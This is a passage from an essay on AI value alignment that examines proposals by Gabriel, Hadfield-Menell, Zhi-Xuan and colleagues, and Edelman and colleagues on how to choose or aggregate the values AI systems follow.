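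Others accept that someone must make a normative choice and ask how to make it without imposing one group's values. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He argues that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if somebody found it, they couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reasoning because, as Rawls argued, reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live.

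Gabriel considers three sources of principles for AI. The first is existing agreement, for example on human rights, which people support for different religious and philosophical reasons. The second is what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which here hides their moral beliefs as well as their position. He thinks they would want safe systems and some human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. The third is voting combined with public debate, which can make a principle binding because people have actually endorsed it.

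Gabriel has doubts about each of these. A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found agreement on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but considerable disagreement about what they meant. Few of the documents came from Africa or from South and Central America. It is also unclear what technology people behind the veil of ignorance would be choosing principles for. Voting requires decisions about who votes and how, which he acknowledges raises "the prospect of regress".

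A deeper problem is that fairness is also a moral value. Gabriel's approach assumes that people are free and equal, which a believer in a natural hierarchy would reject. He would also limit oppressive uses of AI even in societies that widely support them. Some people will therefore live with principles they don't accept. He could reply that every approach has this result, and that one based on equality is the easiest to justify to those it overrules. This is a good argument, but it is a moral one, so it doesn't make his choice neutral.

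Hadfield-Menell would rather decide as little as possible in advance. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he worries that anyone who picks an aggregation method indirectly imposes their own morals. The host, Lucas Perry, objects that some agent has to decide eventually. Hadfield-Menell answers that no single agent decided how societies combine preferences, because those methods developed through coordination and argument. If he had to design a system, he would devote equal "optimization effort" to each individual and let this "parliament" work out how to aggregate values. AI agents might argue on people's behalf, in something like a future version of the courts.

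An open process can correct its own rules, and people can raise considerations that the designer never thought of. But equal effort for each individual is already a weighting, and it requires a list of individuals. Arguments also have to end. If the street's 100 adults each had an equally skilled advocate and still disagreed, a majority vote would give them A. So would a rule requiring unanimity for any change, since A leaves the street as it is. If the pavements had already been widened, the same rule would give them B. The designer must therefore choose what happens when people fail to agree, and this choice can matter as much as a voting rule.

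Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a machine should aim at everyone's combined preferences. They want each system to follow norms that suit its social role and that the people with a stake in the system would negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without manipulating her or harming others. On their account, much RLHF already works this way, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

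Roles can help to select evidence. Baum's fast-driving environmentalist is a hard case if the car has to find out what she truly wants, but a much easier one if it has to drive as a good car should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Their answer is good evidence that they would enjoy it but poor evidence about whether the chatbot should generate the stories, and the agreed norms for such a system might give copyright holders a veto.

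Negotiation could fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use norms people *would* agree to, that groups could run separate systems where these hardly affect outsiders, and that agreeing on norms is easier than ranking every possible outcome. These replies are weakest for high-stakes systems. A powerful system may affect everyone, so separate systems are no solution, and people without bargaining power, such as future generations, depend entirely on hypothetical agreement. Someone must then say who the parties to that agreement are and what makes it fair, which reintroduces the boundary problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that fairness may require more than mutual benefit, perhaps norms that nobody could reasonably reject, but what counts as reasonable is another normative question.

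Edelman and colleagues argue that the normative choice comes even earlier, when a researcher decides which questions to ask. People could compare infinitely many pairs of options, so the researcher must pick a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, the researcher might ask about telling the truth when it would be unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. She can recognise these as good questions only if she already understands what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues conclude that a researcher needs a theory of value to elicit preferences effectively.

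Researchers can let people supply the topics, as the kidney study did. Researchers still had to sort the answers into categories, so some prior idea of what to look for seems unavoidable. But this supports the claim that inference needs assumptions more than the claim that it needs a moral theory. A linguist needs a concept of grammar to study a dialect, but can use it without judging how people ought to speak.

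The remedy that Edelman and colleagues propose does require such judgements. They want "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and separate lasting values from cravings, fads and social pressure. They compare these models to a grammar because the models would limit what can count as a value but leave people free to choose which values to hold. By their own account, the models are still mostly theoretical. The aim is to pick out what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and responsibility, which gives the majority a say in what counts as a value for everyone else. If a woman considers risk part of a good life, the model could still record her gambling as an addiction because most people would see it that way.
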